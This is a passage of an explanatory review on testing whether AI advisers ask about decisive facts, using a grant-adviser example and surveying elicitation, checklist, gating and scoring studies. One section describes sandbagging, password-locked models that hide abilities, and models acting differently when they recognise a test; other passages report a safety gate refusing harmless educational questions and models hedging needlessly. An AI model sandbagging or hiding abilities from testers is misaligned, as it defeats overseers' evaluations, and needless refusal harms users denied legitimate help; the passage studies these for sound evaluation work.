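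The researchers then compared the probabilities the models gave to calling and declining. They summarised this as an *AUROC*, the chance that a model leans further towards declining on a randomly chosen unsuitable request than on a randomly chosen suitable one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and perfect separation would score 1. All four models scored between 0.94 and 0.98, including the one that hardly ever declined.

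The models could distinguish unsuitable requests from suitable ones but were set to decline too rarely. When Hu and Ramachandran picked a new cut-off for each model using separate data, the models declined 87–92% of the unsuitable requests and still called a tool for 89–97% of the suitable ones.

The smallest model seemed to fail in the same way when it had to decide whether a computer command was safe to run without a person's approval. It approved only 2.9% of the safe commands and sent the rest to a human. But this time the AUROC was 0.548, barely better than a coin flip, so a new cut-off had no useful signal to recover. Someone who saw only the outputs could not have told the two failures apart.

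A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a new cut-off will be good enough. The largest model had an AUROC of 0.959 on the commands but wrongly approved 46.3% of the unsafe ones. A new cut-off lowered this to 19.8%, still above the 16.7% the researchers would accept.

To use this test on the grant adviser, a tester would need two versions of each owner's message, one that says nothing about earlier grants and one that rules them out. The tester could then check whether the adviser gives a higher probability to asking in the first version. Comparing barred firms with eligible ones wouldn't work, because their messages look the same until the adviser asks. The tester also needs access to the model's probabilities, and the test works best when the model chooses between a few fixed outputs. A question about earlier grants could begin in dozens of ways, so the first few words may show that the adviser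 is likely to ask something, but not what it would ask about.

Researchers can also look for the signal inside the model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trains *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect which abilities a user's request calls for. The probes picked up distinctions that the models didn't express when asked. But the paper doesn't test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool, and it says that other prompts or training might have got the models to state the distinctions. So a probe that detects "earlier grants matter here" inside the grant adviser would be weaker evidence of a usable ability than a reminder that gets the adviser to ask about earlier grants.

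### Asking the same thing ten times

Repeating a test can show whether a model misses a fact by chance or consistently. Suppose the grant adviser interviews each firm ten times. If it has an independent 20% chance of asking about earlier grants in every interview, it will ask at least once for

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

of firms. But if it always asks one firm in five and never asks the rest, the figure will stay at 20% however often the tester repeats the interviews. Both advisers have the same average. The first has the ability and uses it unreliably, while the second probably needs a different prompt or more training. Neither is much comfort to an owner who has only one conversation.

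The same method can bring out facts that a model knows but doesn't state. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor political topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models often refuse to answer or give false answers, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they must know at least some of the facts.

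The test set has 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts. The researchers asked each question ten times and pooled the replies. They counted a fact as found if the replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it. They found 26% of the facts in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's replies. After they trained the model on examples of honest answers unrelated to the censored topics, they found 73%.

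The model must have known the extra facts already, since nothing in the training could have taught them. But ten tries with the original model got only 26%, and most of what it knew didn't come out until the researchers changed the model itself. So a tester who gets nothing from repeated interviews can't conclude that the grant adviser lacks the knowledge.

The starting figure of 26% is low partly because of how the researchers chose their questions. They kept the 100 out of 960 that another Qwen3 model answered least accurately, and set ten aside for tuning their methods. The gap between 26% and 73% is still far too large for this selection to explain, because both figures come from the same questions.

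Casademunt and colleagues also had the censored models judge their own answers. When the researchers presented these answers as another model's work, the censored models spotted false ones almost as well as an uncensored model. A tester could similarly show the grant adviser its own interview, labelled as a colleague's, and ask whether the advice was safe to follow. If it replies that nobody asked about earlier grants, it had the knowledge it needed to ask about them. The label seems to matter, because when the researchers asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking directly whether its last answer was inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

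### Could the model be holding back?

The censored models withhold facts because their developers trained them to. In principle, a model could also do badly in a test on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. To study this, researchers in *The Elicitation Game* trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tested which elicitation techniques could reveal it. A model like that could fail all of the grant adviser's interview checks and still have the ability. But researchers built these models to hide something, so they don't show that an ordinary chatbot does the same.

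A model that hides an ability must still use it to recognise what to avoid, and this can show in its answers. If the grant adviser can't tell which of four questions matters, it should pick the right one by chance about 50 times in 200. If it does so only 20 times, it must be recognising the right question and avoiding it. Twins can also reveal a hidden ability. An adviser that doesn't consider earlier funding will neglect all of it, while one that is hiding its ability might ask about grants from other schemes and skip only the one that counts.

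The tester could also change what the adviser believes is at stake. In one version of the test, the adviser's instructions would state that high-scoring advisers will be deployed, and in another that they will face new restrictions. An adviser that lacks the ability to ask about earlier grants should do about equally badly in both. If it asks about them far more often in the first version, it can do so when it has a reason to.

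Deliberate underperformance doesn't explain the medical results well. In the conversations where Hua and colleagues' patient disclosed facts only when asked, the models elicited the long car ride every time but the diabetes almost never. Both facts were decisive, and a model trying to look incapable would have no obvious reason to find one and miss the other. The simpler explanation is that models ask about whatever continues the patient's topic.

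A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test, even if it isn't deliberately underperforming. Exam questions usually contain everything needed to answer them, so a model that treats the joinery's message as an exam question may not ask for missing information. Or it may take more care than it would with a real owner, and the test would then make it look better than it is.

A tester could measure this by keeping the facts the same and changing how much the message looks like a test. One version could be a tidy third-person summary, and the other a hurried message with spelling mistakes and a complaint about the supplier. The difference in how often the adviser asks about earlier grants would show how much the appearance matters. Asking the adviser afterwards whether it thought it was in a test is less reliable, because the question suggests the answer. The best comparison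 would be with real conversations about similar firms, if the developer has records and permission to use them. If the adviser also asks real owners about earlier grants only 20% of the time, awareness of the test can't be the reason it asks so rarely.

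## What raises the rate for decisive facts, and what does it cost?

A developer who knows the step where the grant adviser loses track of the earlier grant can try to fix it. The best evidence so far is for procedures that make a model list the facts it needs before it decides. Training can make models ask questions far more often, but researchers have mostly rewarded and measured the total number of facts, so it's unclear how much training helps with the decisive ones.

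### Telling a model not to decide

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction to withhold a decision when information is missing. *Learning When Not to Decide* tests this with 250 questions about unemployment insurance in Colorado. In 56% of them, the researchers withheld facts (usually only a few) that the decision depends on, so the correct response is "inconclusive". Every system received the same statutes and official guidance.

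The longer instructions told the models to answer "inconclusive" if a critical fact was missing, to assume nothing the case didn't state, and to check every deadline and threshold. The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method, SPEC.

| Correct answers | Incomplete cases | Complete cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, ordinary prompt | 8% | 84% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer instructions | 44% | 90% | 64% |
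| Gemini 3, ordinary prompt | 15% | 90% | 48% |
| Gemini 3, longer instructions | 65% | 88% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2, ordinary prompt | 30% | 85% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2, longer instructions | 90% | 68% | 80% |
| SPEC, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% | 89% |

With an ordinary prompt, all of these models scored lower overall than the 56% a program would get by always answering "inconclusive". The instructions helped every model with the incomplete cases, but they also lowered GPT-5.2's score on complete cases by 17 points. With a more elaborate prompt that made it explore several lines of reasoning and look for gaps, GPT-5.2 scored 96% on incomplete cases and 53% on complete ones. That is close to the indiscriminate hedging that *InsufficiencyBench* found in some models.

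A needless "inconclusive" delays money for someone who has lost a job, but deciding too early can be worse. The researchers cite an automated system in Michigan that falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud.

### Listing what the decision needs

SPEC stands for Structured Prompting for Evidence Checklists. It retrieves the relevant law and guidance, then divides the work among three agents.

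1. The extractor turns the retrieved passages into a checklist of requirements. It isn't allowed to assess the case.
2. The checker compares each requirement with the facts. It either quotes the words that satisfy the requirement or marks it "unaddressed", and then judges whether the gap could affect the outcome.
3. The supervisor reviews the checklist and the checker's marks, and can overturn them.

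If no critical gap remains, SPEC makes a decision. Otherwise it answers "inconclusive" and lists what the adjudicator still needs to find out.

For the joinery, the extractor would copy the three-year bar from the scheme's rules. The checker would find nothing about earlier grants in the owner's message and mark the item as unaddressed. The supervisor would confirm that the gap is critical, and the owner would get a question about earlier grants instead of advice to apply.

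SPEC's rules forbid treating silence as a "no", which GPT-4o kept doing on the psychiatric intake forms. They also prevent some needless hedging by counting a stated fact as established unless another stated fact contradicts it. But the longer instructions contained these rules too, so the rules alone can't explain SPEC's advantage.

The separate steps seem to matter. When a single agent did all three jobs in one pass, it got 75% of incomplete cases and 83% of complete ones right. Its score on incomplete cases was already much better than the 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the longer instructions. Merging only the checker and the supervisor gave 70% and 85%, so a second look by a separate agent was worthwhile. Using separate agents also costs more, since every case needs several model calls.

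SPEC's lead over the best alternative depends on how many cases are incomplete. The researchers cite a study in which real adjudicators looked for more facts in 87% of claims, and suggest that SPEC's advantage would probably be greater in practice. It would be greater over Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the longer instructions, but not over GPT-5.2. If 87% of cases were incomplete, GPT-5.2 would score

0.87 × 90% + 0.13 × 68% = 87%,

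only two points behind SPEC.

These gains are on decisive facts, because the researchers withheld only facts that the decision needed. SPEC got at least 83% right however many facts were missing, even when there was just one, as with the joinery. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an ordinary prompt caught 7% of the cases that lacked one fact.

However, the incomplete cases contain no disqualifying facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's usual mistake was to deny benefits without grounds, which it did in 68% of these cases. The test also ends when the model identifies what is missing, so we don't know whether SPEC's list of gaps would lead to good questions in a conversation or whether claimants would answer them correctly.

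### Deciding when a history is complete

An interviewer also needs a rule for when to stop. In Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *DocCHA*, a model acting as a doctor calculates a score for how sufficient the patient's history is:

sufficiency = 0.4 × coverage + 0.3 × relevance + 0.3 × certainty.

The model first lists the kinds of history, such as travel or chronic illness, that it expects to need for the most likely diagnoses. Coverage is the share of these that the conversation has addressed. Relevance measures how close in meaning the patient's history is to the symptoms and likely diagnoses. Certainty measures how definite the patient's statements are. While the score is below a threshold, the model keeps asking about the history, up to four questions.

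The certainty part could help with vague replies. A patient who answers "not really" would lower the score, which makes a follow-up more likely.

But an average lets good answers on some subjects make up for a missing one. Suppose the model expects ten kinds of history and has covered all but drug allergies, with a relevance of 0.8 and a certainty of 0.9. The score is

(0.4 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.9) = 0.87.

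Full coverage would raise it only to 0.91. If the threshold were 0.85, the model would stop without asking about allergies.

Allergies might not be on the list, because they matter for the treatment and the prompt covers history that would confirm or rule out the likely diagnosis.

The measured gains are small. On 100 online consultations about children in China, DocCHA raised GPT-4o's diagnostic accuracy from 90.7% to 95.9% and the share of facts it obtained from 52.1% to 54.5%. Conversations averaged 7.1 turns instead of 6.8. Without the history score, accuracy was still 95.1% and the share of facts 54.3%, so the score contributed little. In the abstract, Liu and colleagues claim an improvement of over 30% in symptom recall, but nothing in the results table is close to that. They measured only total coverage, so we can't tell whether the extra facts were decisive.

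### A fixed check before the answer

A *gate* blocks an answer until the system has made a particular check, however well the rest of the interview went. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, describe one in a system their company, TietAI, built to answer clinicians' questions. Before writing a prescription, discharge leaflet or similar document, the system must check the drug and the patient's condition against a short table of dangerous pairs, such as loperamide (a diarrhoea medicine) with fever, or isotretinoin (an acne medicine) with pregnancy. If it finds a match, it refuses or adds a warning.

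The gate added 2.2 points to the system's score on the 525 tasks of HealthBench Professional, a benchmark from OpenAI, and 5.0 points on the adversarial tasks. The overall gain is about the size of the sampling error in a single score, so it could be partly chance. The score also covers the whole answer, so it doesn't measure how often the system catches contraindications.

An earlier version ran the check on every kind of task and scored 13.8 points lower in a trial of 50 tasks. It had started refusing educational questions that merely mentioned a drug. Results from 50 tasks are unreliable (another change gained 3.4 points on 50 tasks and then lost 2.5 on all 525), but the refusals are a plausible explanation for the drop. The grant adviser should run its check before telling a firm to apply, not when someone asks how the scheme works.

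This gate connects two facts already in the model's context. As Cruz and Rey-Blanco describe it, it doesn't trigger a question about a pregnancy that nobody has mentioned. To catch the joinery's earlier grant, the gate would have to trigger a question when a fact is unknown.

A fixed table also misses any danger it doesn't list. The pairs listed in the paper don't include penicillin with a penicillin allergy. The researchers also developed the system on the same 525 tasks they report, so the table may suit those tasks better than new ones. SPEC is more flexible because it builds a new checklist from the guidance for each case, but the guidance still has to mention the disqualifying condition. If the grant adviser's table listed only earlier grants and unpaid tax, a firm barred for fraud would pass every check, and the owner might trust the advice more because of the checks.

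### Rewarding single questions

Unlike procedures, training changes the model itself, including which questions it tends to ask. Rewarding whole conversations is a crude way to do this, because a good question in a poor interview gets a low reward. Zhang and colleagues, who built VagueBench, therefore developed DialogGRPO, which scores each question separately.

Most of the work happens before training starts, when the method maps where each question can lead. For each request, a separate model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers them. Each useful answer leads to a new state, defined by the facts known so far, and that model proposes more questions from there. If two routes lead to the same set of facts, the method merges them.

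The score for a question that brings out something new is

question score = immediate gain + average value of the conversations that could follow.

The immediate gain grows with the number of new facts, up to a cap. The value of a possible conversation is how well its final answer covers the full request, minus a penalty for each turn. The method compares each question with the others at the same point on the map, then trains the model to favour those scoring above average. A question can therefore be rewarded for leading to better questions later.

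After training, Qwen3.5-27B asked about 88.4% of requests with an unclear purpose, up from 1.6%, and its F1 score for answer coverage rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Most of the gain came from training the model to imitate the best conversations on the map, which alone gave 82.0% and 0.60. Training on comparisons between single questions added the rest.

The habit of asking carried over only partly to other material. On the AmbigQA question set, the trained model asked for clarification on 16.3% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1.1%. Zhang and colleagues expect smaller gains with real people, who are less cooperative than the simulated user.

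#### Why a reward for coverage favours easy facts

DialogGRPO gives every missing fact the same weight, so its results don't show whether the trained model finds more of the decisive ones. The reward could even make the model less likely to find them.

Suppose the grant adviser has found five of the ten facts about the joinery, all routine, and has one question left. Asking about the machine would reveal two more routine facts, the price and the supplier, and raise coverage from 50% to 70%. Asking about earlier grants would raise coverage only to 60%, but it is the only one of the two questions that can change the advice. A reward for coverage therefore favours the wrong question.

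A developer could give the earlier grant more weight. Any weight above 2 would be enough for the joinery, but the adviser has to learn from many firms, most of which have never had the grant. DialogGRPO treats a question that matches no hidden fact as a wasted turn. If one firm in twenty has had the grant and a "no" gets no reward, the question's average reward is 0.05 times the weight. The weight would have to be more than 40 for that average to exceed the reward of 2 for asking about the machine. With a lower weight, training could teach the adviser not to ask about earlier grants.

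Counting "no earlier grant" as a fact worth finding would be simpler. The adviser can't safely say "apply" until it knows whether the owner has had an earlier grant, so the question is useful whichever way the owner replies.

### Drawing out what people would rather hide

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RPS*, train a small program to help a model question people who conceal things. In each round, the program chooses one of four strategies:

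- inviting the person to tell the story freely
- asking narrow questions about specific details
- checking details against each other
- confronting the person with gaps in their account.

The model then writes a question in that style. The program's reward is the share of the remaining gap that the question closes:

reward = (gap before − gap after) ÷ gap before.

Here the gap is the distance between what the model has learned and the full facts. Dividing by the gap that existed before the question keeps the reward from shrinking as the interview goes on.

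The IELegal benchmark contains 1,000 Chinese criminal cases and another 1,000 to which a language model added plausible details. A language model also sorted the facts by whether they help the defendant, hurt the defendant or do neither. The simulated defendant must admit a harmful fact if asked about it directly, but can otherwise leave it out.

After ten rounds, RPS had the highest score on both sets of cases, beating every fixed strategy and a model that wrote a new strategy before each round. On the cases with added details, RPS started slowly, and open-ended questioning came second.

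The score can't show whether the model obtained the harmful facts. It takes each item the model obtained, finds the most similar fact in the case, and averages the similarities. As the formula is written, a missing fact doesn't lower the score, so a model that learned only the date and the place could score very well. Wang and colleagues give no separate result for harmful facts. They show that switching strategies improved this score, but it doesn't measure how often models obtain decisive facts, and it isn't a proper measure of coverage.

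The simulated defendant is also easier to question than many real people, because it never lies when asked directly. Confronting people has risks too. One sample question for that strategy includes the claim that surveillance footage contradicts the client's account. A model that copied this without having footage would be inventing evidence, and a client who realised this might stop cooperating.

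### Learning from human interviewers

A model might learn to interview by imitating people who do it for a living. For *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) collected 2,281 real conversations, including oral histories, court arguments, academic interviews and journalism. They trained three small models to produce the interviewer's next question from the previous five turns.

Training made the models' questions shorter and more like those of the human interviewers. In academic interviews, Llama-3.1-8B's questions averaged 39.5 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) when it had only instructions and 11.2 after it learned to imitate the interviewers, whose own questions averaged 16.9. The trained models also moved to new topics about as readily as the humans did, while the models with only instructions tended to stay on old ones. Changing topics more readily could help a model find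 facts outside the user's chosen topic, but nobody answered the new questions, so we can't tell from this study whether they bring out more facts of any kind.

Human raters preferred the models that were given only instructions. When scoring how well the questions probed, they gave those models 4.17 out of 5, the real interviewers 3.71 and the trained models 3.57 or less. De Lima and Yang suggest that the raters rewarded longer, more polished questions. If so, the ratings are weak evidence against the training, but there is also little evidence for it.

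One version of the training rewarded each question by the number of new names, places, dates and similar items in the reply. This is even less suited to disqualifying facts than counting all facts equally. A question could earn three points if the joinery's owner names the supplier, the town and the month of delivery, but none if the owner says, "Yes, we've had that one before."

### Which remedy fits which fault

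The grant adviser's tester can use the earlier checks to choose between these remedies. The pairings in the table are based on how each remedy works, because nobody has compared the remedies on the same model and facts.

| What goes wrong | Remedy to try first | What it may leave unrepaired |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser doesn't know the three-year rule | Supply the scheme's rules and build a checklist from them | Bars in documents it doesn't have |
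| It assumes there was no earlier grant | A checklist that doesn't treat silence as "no", as in SPEC | Owners who give a wrong answer |
| It gives advice without asking anything | An instruction to ask first, or training like DialogGRPO | Choosing the question that matters |
| It accepts a vague reply | A certainty score, as in DocCHA | Subjects it never raises |
| The owner avoids mentioning the grant | Direct questions, which RPS can learn to choose | Owners who lie when asked |
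| It has the fact but still says "apply" | A gate before the advice, as in MDIA | Bars missing from the gate's table |

A fix for the wrong fault may appear to work. Hua and colleagues' instructions led the models to ask more questions, but rarely the one about diabetes. A developer who measured only how often the models asked questions would have thought the problem was solved.

### What extra questions cost

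The simplest drawback is asking for information when nothing is missing. Zhang and colleagues found that over half of the requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests, half complete and half with an unclear purpose. The rates Zhang and colleagues measured for Qwen3.5-27B would then give these results. "Uncertainty of Thoughts" is an existing method that decides what to ask by doing extra computation at the time of the request.

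| Version of the model | Asks about incomplete requests | Asks about complete requests | Needless share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| Told to ask questions | 192 | 214 | 53% |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 294 | 282 | 49% |
| DialogGRPO | 442 | 26 | 6% |

Only DialogGRPO brought the needless share well below half, so a model can ask far more often without wasting half of its questions.

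Longer interviews may also drive people away. None of these studies measured this, because simulated users don't get bored. Suppose that 3% of owners give up each time the grant adviser asks a question. If it asks about earlier grants fifteenth, only

0.97¹⁵ = 63%

of owners will still be there to answer. If it asks about them first, 97% will. A longer checklist can therefore lower the elicitation rate for a disqualifying fact unless the most valuable questions come first.

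An adviser that checked for every possible disqualifying fact would have to ask each owner about criminal convictions and personal debts, which is intrusive as well as tedious. Zhang and colleagues warn that models trained to ask questions could press people for personal information that the task doesn't need. They recommend limiting what a model may ask for and letting users decline to answer.

Rare exclusions are the hardest to handle. Suppose the scheme has forty other exclusions, each affecting one firm in a thousand, and a barred firm still loses £1,000 by applying. Asking about any one of them saves £1 on average, less than the £2 a question costs, so no single question meets the asking threshold. Together, though, the forty exclusions cost the average firm about £40. The adviser could list them all in one question or state them as conditions when it proposes an answer. Either would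 take one turn, but an owner might skim the list and miss the exclusion that applies.

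## How should a test be built and reported so that a missed disqualifier shows?

A developer who gives the grant adviser a checklist will want to know whether the adviser now warns the firms it used to miss. Total coverage doesn't show this well, so the tester has to design the test around disqualifying facts from the start.

### Label the facts by experiment

An expert can read the scheme's rules and mark the facts that seem decisive, but it's hard to guess which facts a model can manage without. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, find out by removing information and watching what happens. They took tasks from three benchmarks for agents, covering office work, code repair and the use of software tools. A language model picked out pieces of information whose loss it expected to matter. The researchers deleted one or two of them, had agents attempt the task several times, and sorted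 the removals by the results:

- *outcome-critical*: every attempt fails
- *divergent*: some attempts succeed, and they end in different ways
- *benign*: every attempt succeeds, so the agents must be inferring what is missing.

Of 233 removals from the office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. So in the 69 divergent and benign cases, agents could succeed without information that a model had picked out as important.

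These labels depend on which agents ran the tasks. In the code-repair tasks labelled outcome-critical, GPT-5.2 never succeeded without asking for the missing information, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. Agents also fail for reasons other than missing information. GPT-5.2 solved only 54% of the outcome-critical office tasks even with full instructions, so a tester should always run the version with full instructions too.

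The other 18 removals went into a fourth category, *new task*. The agents all reached the same result, and a judge model rated it a proper answer to the altered request. For example, removing the age range from "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" leaves a different but complete request. Pu and colleagues discard these cases, which is reasonable for their purpose but risky for disqualifying facts. If the joinery leaves its earlier grant out of its message, the adviser may say "apply" every time. A judge could easily call that a proper answer to the message and discard the case, although the joinery is still ineligible. The tester therefore needs to take the correct answer from the scheme's rules and use the experiment to check whether the adviser can reach it without the fact.

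How the tester removes a fact also affects the result. When Pu and colleagues replaced information with a vague phrase, 173 removals were outcome-critical, compared with 146 when they deleted it. They suggest that a phrase like "the file" encourages a confident wrong assumption, while a clean deletion makes the gap easier to notice. Some of the simulated owners should therefore write "we've had a bit of support before" instead of leaving the fact out.

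The answer key also needs a date, because a rule change can change the correct answer. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an account under review for abusing a referral scheme. The correct decision changed from taking no action to closing the account when the rule was amended, although the facts stayed the same. Similarly, if the grant scheme shortened its bar from three years to one, the joinery would become eligible and the old key would mark good advice as wrong.

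Finally, the tester should fix the labels before running the models under test. *Beyond Omission* (Roy, 2026) did this for 157 tasks, marking a requirement as critical if omitting it could by itself defeat the task or create a serious risk. Fixing the labels first stops a tester from deciding, after seeing the results, that the facts a model missed were the ones that mattered.

### Pair each barred firm with an eligible one

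Suppose the tester has 40 barred firms. For each one, they write a matching eligible firm that differs only in that its earlier grant came from a different scheme. The owner's opening message is the same in both versions, so the adviser can tell them apart only by asking. The adviser passes the pair if it tells the barred firm not to apply and the eligible firm to go ahead.

An adviser that tells everyone to apply gets half of the 80 interviews right but passes no pairs, and so does one that tells everyone not to. Guessing at random doesn't help much either. If an adviser never asks and says "don't apply" with probability r, its chance of passing a pair is

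r × (1 − r),

which is never more than 25%. A score well above 25% is therefore good evidence that the adviser is obtaining the fact and using it.

The adviser could get around this by telling both firms, "Apply, provided you haven't had this grant in the last three years," which is correct for both and requires no questions. This may be good advice for an owner who reads it carefully. The tester should decide beforehand whether it counts as a pass, and report how often the adviser uses it.

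In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea to test agents that operate websites. Their benchmark, WebStep, has 1,800 tasks on ten imitation sites, including a shop and a mail service. Many tasks include decoys that look the same as the right item in a list but differ in a detail shown only on the item's own page, such as the seller. When the number of decoys rose from one to three, the two strongest agents kept roughly 90% of their success at finding the right item, while the other four kept between 51% and 74%.

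The pairs should also cover several different disqualifying facts. If all 40 pairs test only for earlier grants, an adviser that has learned to ask every firm about them would pass and still miss unpaid tax.

### Score the same interview in three ways

Suppose the adviser interviews the joinery, learns all nine routine facts, never asks about earlier grants, and says "apply". In a second, shorter interview, it learns only four routine facts and the earlier grant, and says "don't apply". The table shows the scores for both interviews under three rules. *Weighted coverage* counts the earlier grant as five facts. The *gate* score is zero if the adviser missed the disqualifying fact, and equals plain coverage otherwise.

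| Scoring rule (invented interviews) | Long interview, wrong advice | Short interview, right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coverage | 9 ÷ 10 = 90% | 5 ÷ 10 = 50% |
| Weighted coverage | 9 ÷ 14 = 64% | 9 ÷ 14 = 64% |
| Gate | 0% | 50% |

Plain coverage gives a higher score to the longer interview, which cost the owner £1,000. Weighted coverage gives both interviews the same score. A weight above five would put the shorter interview ahead, but the weight needed depends on how many routine facts the case contains. Even with a weight of 20, the longer interview would still score 31%, and the adviser could make up the loss with thorough interviews of other firms.

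*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with roughly 30 criteria per case, scores plain coverage of those criteria and warns that this doesn't capture how serious each error is. *GAPS* (2025), another medical benchmark, uses weights and penalties but sets the score to zero after any critical error.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, combines gates with a milder penalty. Failing a gate gives a score of zero, while failing a "blocker" caps the score at, for example, 60%. The benchmark keeps partial credit because four of the models earned full marks in only 1.0% to 3.8% of runs, so a pass-or-fail score would barely distinguish them. For the joinery, a 60% cap would be too lenient, because the long interview would still beat the short one. Such a cap would suit a decisive fact that changes the size of the grant without ruling it out.

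The tester should use gates only for facts that the flip test showed to be disqualifiers, because too many gates would exaggerate failure, as all-or-nothing scoring did in KWBench.

An average can also hide a pattern across many cases. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study by Ismail and colleagues in which models met 80–90% of the low-stakes criteria but only 32.4–41.7% of the ones that clinicians had weighted most heavily. A single total would have hidden this gap. The study had five scenarios, which the clinicians made difficult on purpose, so the gap may be much smaller in ordinary cases. The criteria also concerned written answers rather than facts drawn out in an interview.

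The gate score should appear next to coverage, because a zero doesn't show how the rest of the interview went. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) also recommends reporting a safety flag alongside the overall score, and warns against counting linked effects as independent errors. If the adviser never asks about earlier grants and then gives the wrong advice as a result, that should count as one failure. The number of missed facts is worth reporting too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, a reviewer agreed that one missing critical fact was enough to flag a note but considered five missing facts far worse.

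#### Deciding what counts as found

A fact can come up in the interview and still be wrong in the adviser's notes, so an adviser that is told "two years ago" and records "five" should fail the gate. Roy's results show how much this kind of error can matter. Three models answered the same questions in English and Bengali. Qwen3.5-9B left out only slightly more critical requirements in Bengali (1.8%) than in English (0.7%), but the share of tasks it answered completely and correctly fell from 56.1% in English to 41.4% in Bengali. In most of the extra failures on critical requirements, the reply addressed the requirement but was incomplete, too vague or wrong.

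The judge model needs a separate check on the items that matter most. Roy's first judge scored 0.96 for agreement with human reviewers on the requirements overall, where 1 is perfect. But it agreed with them on only 25 of 30 safety checks, partly because its instructions didn't define how serious an error had to be. Roy revised the instructions and tested them on new examples before scoring any of the models' answers.

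### Stop the clock when the adviser answers

Suppose the adviser says "apply" in its fourth message and asks about earlier grants in its sixth. A judge that reads the finished transcript will mark the fact as found, even though the owner may have left the chat before the question. ChatGPT's reply to the vomiting patient had the same flaw, because it asked about medical conditions after giving home-care advice.

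Chung and colleagues avoid this by measuring coverage at the moment of commitment. Each of their websites keeps a hidden record of what the agent has seen. For every task, the benchmark lists the pieces of information that bear on the choice, and

coverage at commitment = relevant pieces seen before the final action ÷ all relevant pieces.

Fara-7B, a small agent from Microsoft, had seen 76.4% of the relevant information when it took the final action, such as placing an order or sending a message, but it succeeded in only 35.7% of tasks. Claude's agent had seen 96.3% and succeeded in 85.3%. Some failures came from mistakes in carrying out the final action, but Fara-7B had found the right item in fewer than half of the tasks, which means many of its failures began earlier.

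This measure still gives every piece of information the same weight, including some that an agent doesn't need. For the grant adviser, a tester could improve on it by recording the turn when each disqualifying fact comes out and the turn when the adviser first recommends something.

A tester can also use the record to see what an agent skipped. Chung and colleagues compared failed and successful attempts at the same task and looked for the last point they had in common. When the failed attempt committed too early, the successful one had most often gone on to open an item's page or look elsewhere on the site. For an adviser that interviews users, the equivalent would be the questions it went on to ask in a successful interview. The tester can then use the checks that remove help one step at a time to find out why the adviser didn't ask those questions in the failed one.

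### Work out how certain the result is

Suppose the adviser finds the disqualifying fact in 8 of the 40 barred cases, a rate of 20%. With so few cases, the true rate could be quite different. The *Wilson interval* gives a reasonable range. For a measured rate p from n cases, its ends are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.2 and n = 40, this becomes

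(0.248 ± 0.133) ÷ 1.096,

or about 10% to 35%. The tester can say that the adviser misses most earlier grants, but not whether it finds one in ten or one in three. Narrowing the range to about five points either side would take roughly 250 barred firms.

The more familiar method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found in simulations that the method's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The method fails completely when a model finds nothing. If the adviser missed all 40 grants, it would give a range of 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 9%.

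Only the barred firms count towards this calculation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) gives the example of a model that catches 88% of 30 positive cases. Its Wilson interval is 72% to 96%, and adding a thousand negative cases wouldn't narrow it.

The routine facts have a different problem. There are 360 of them in the 40 barred cases, and if the adviser finds 85%, treating them as independent gives a margin of about four points either way. But nine facts come from each interview, and a talkative owner may supply all nine. The effective number of facts is roughly

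360 ÷ (1 + 8ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between facts in the same interview. If ρ is 0.3, the 360 facts are worth about 106 independent ones and the margin grows to seven points. If all nine always came out together or not at all, they would be worth only 40.

This adjustment can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with several questions about each passage. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models play games, the intervals became about four times as wide. Disqualifying facts can be grouped too. If all 40 firms have had the same earlier grant, the test contains only one kind of disqualifying fact, and we can't infer anything about unpaid tax from the 20%.

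#### Comparing two versions

Suppose the developer adds the checklist and the adviser finds 16 of the 40 grants instead of 8. Miller recommends comparing the two versions case by case, because both faced the same firms. If we compared only their intervals, the improvement might seem doubtful, because the new interval, 26% to 55%, overlaps the old one.

A tester who publishes only the two totals, eight and sixteen, hides how many grants the new version gained and lost. If it found the same eight grants as the old version and eight more, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If it found twelve that the old version missed but lost four that the old version had found, the total would still be sixteen, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

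### Run every case several times

An adviser that catches the earlier grant 60% of the time might look fairly good. If its runs are independent, the chance that it succeeds four times out of four is

0.6⁴ = 13%.

If four owners in the joinery's position asked for advice, there would be an 87% chance that at least one got no warning.

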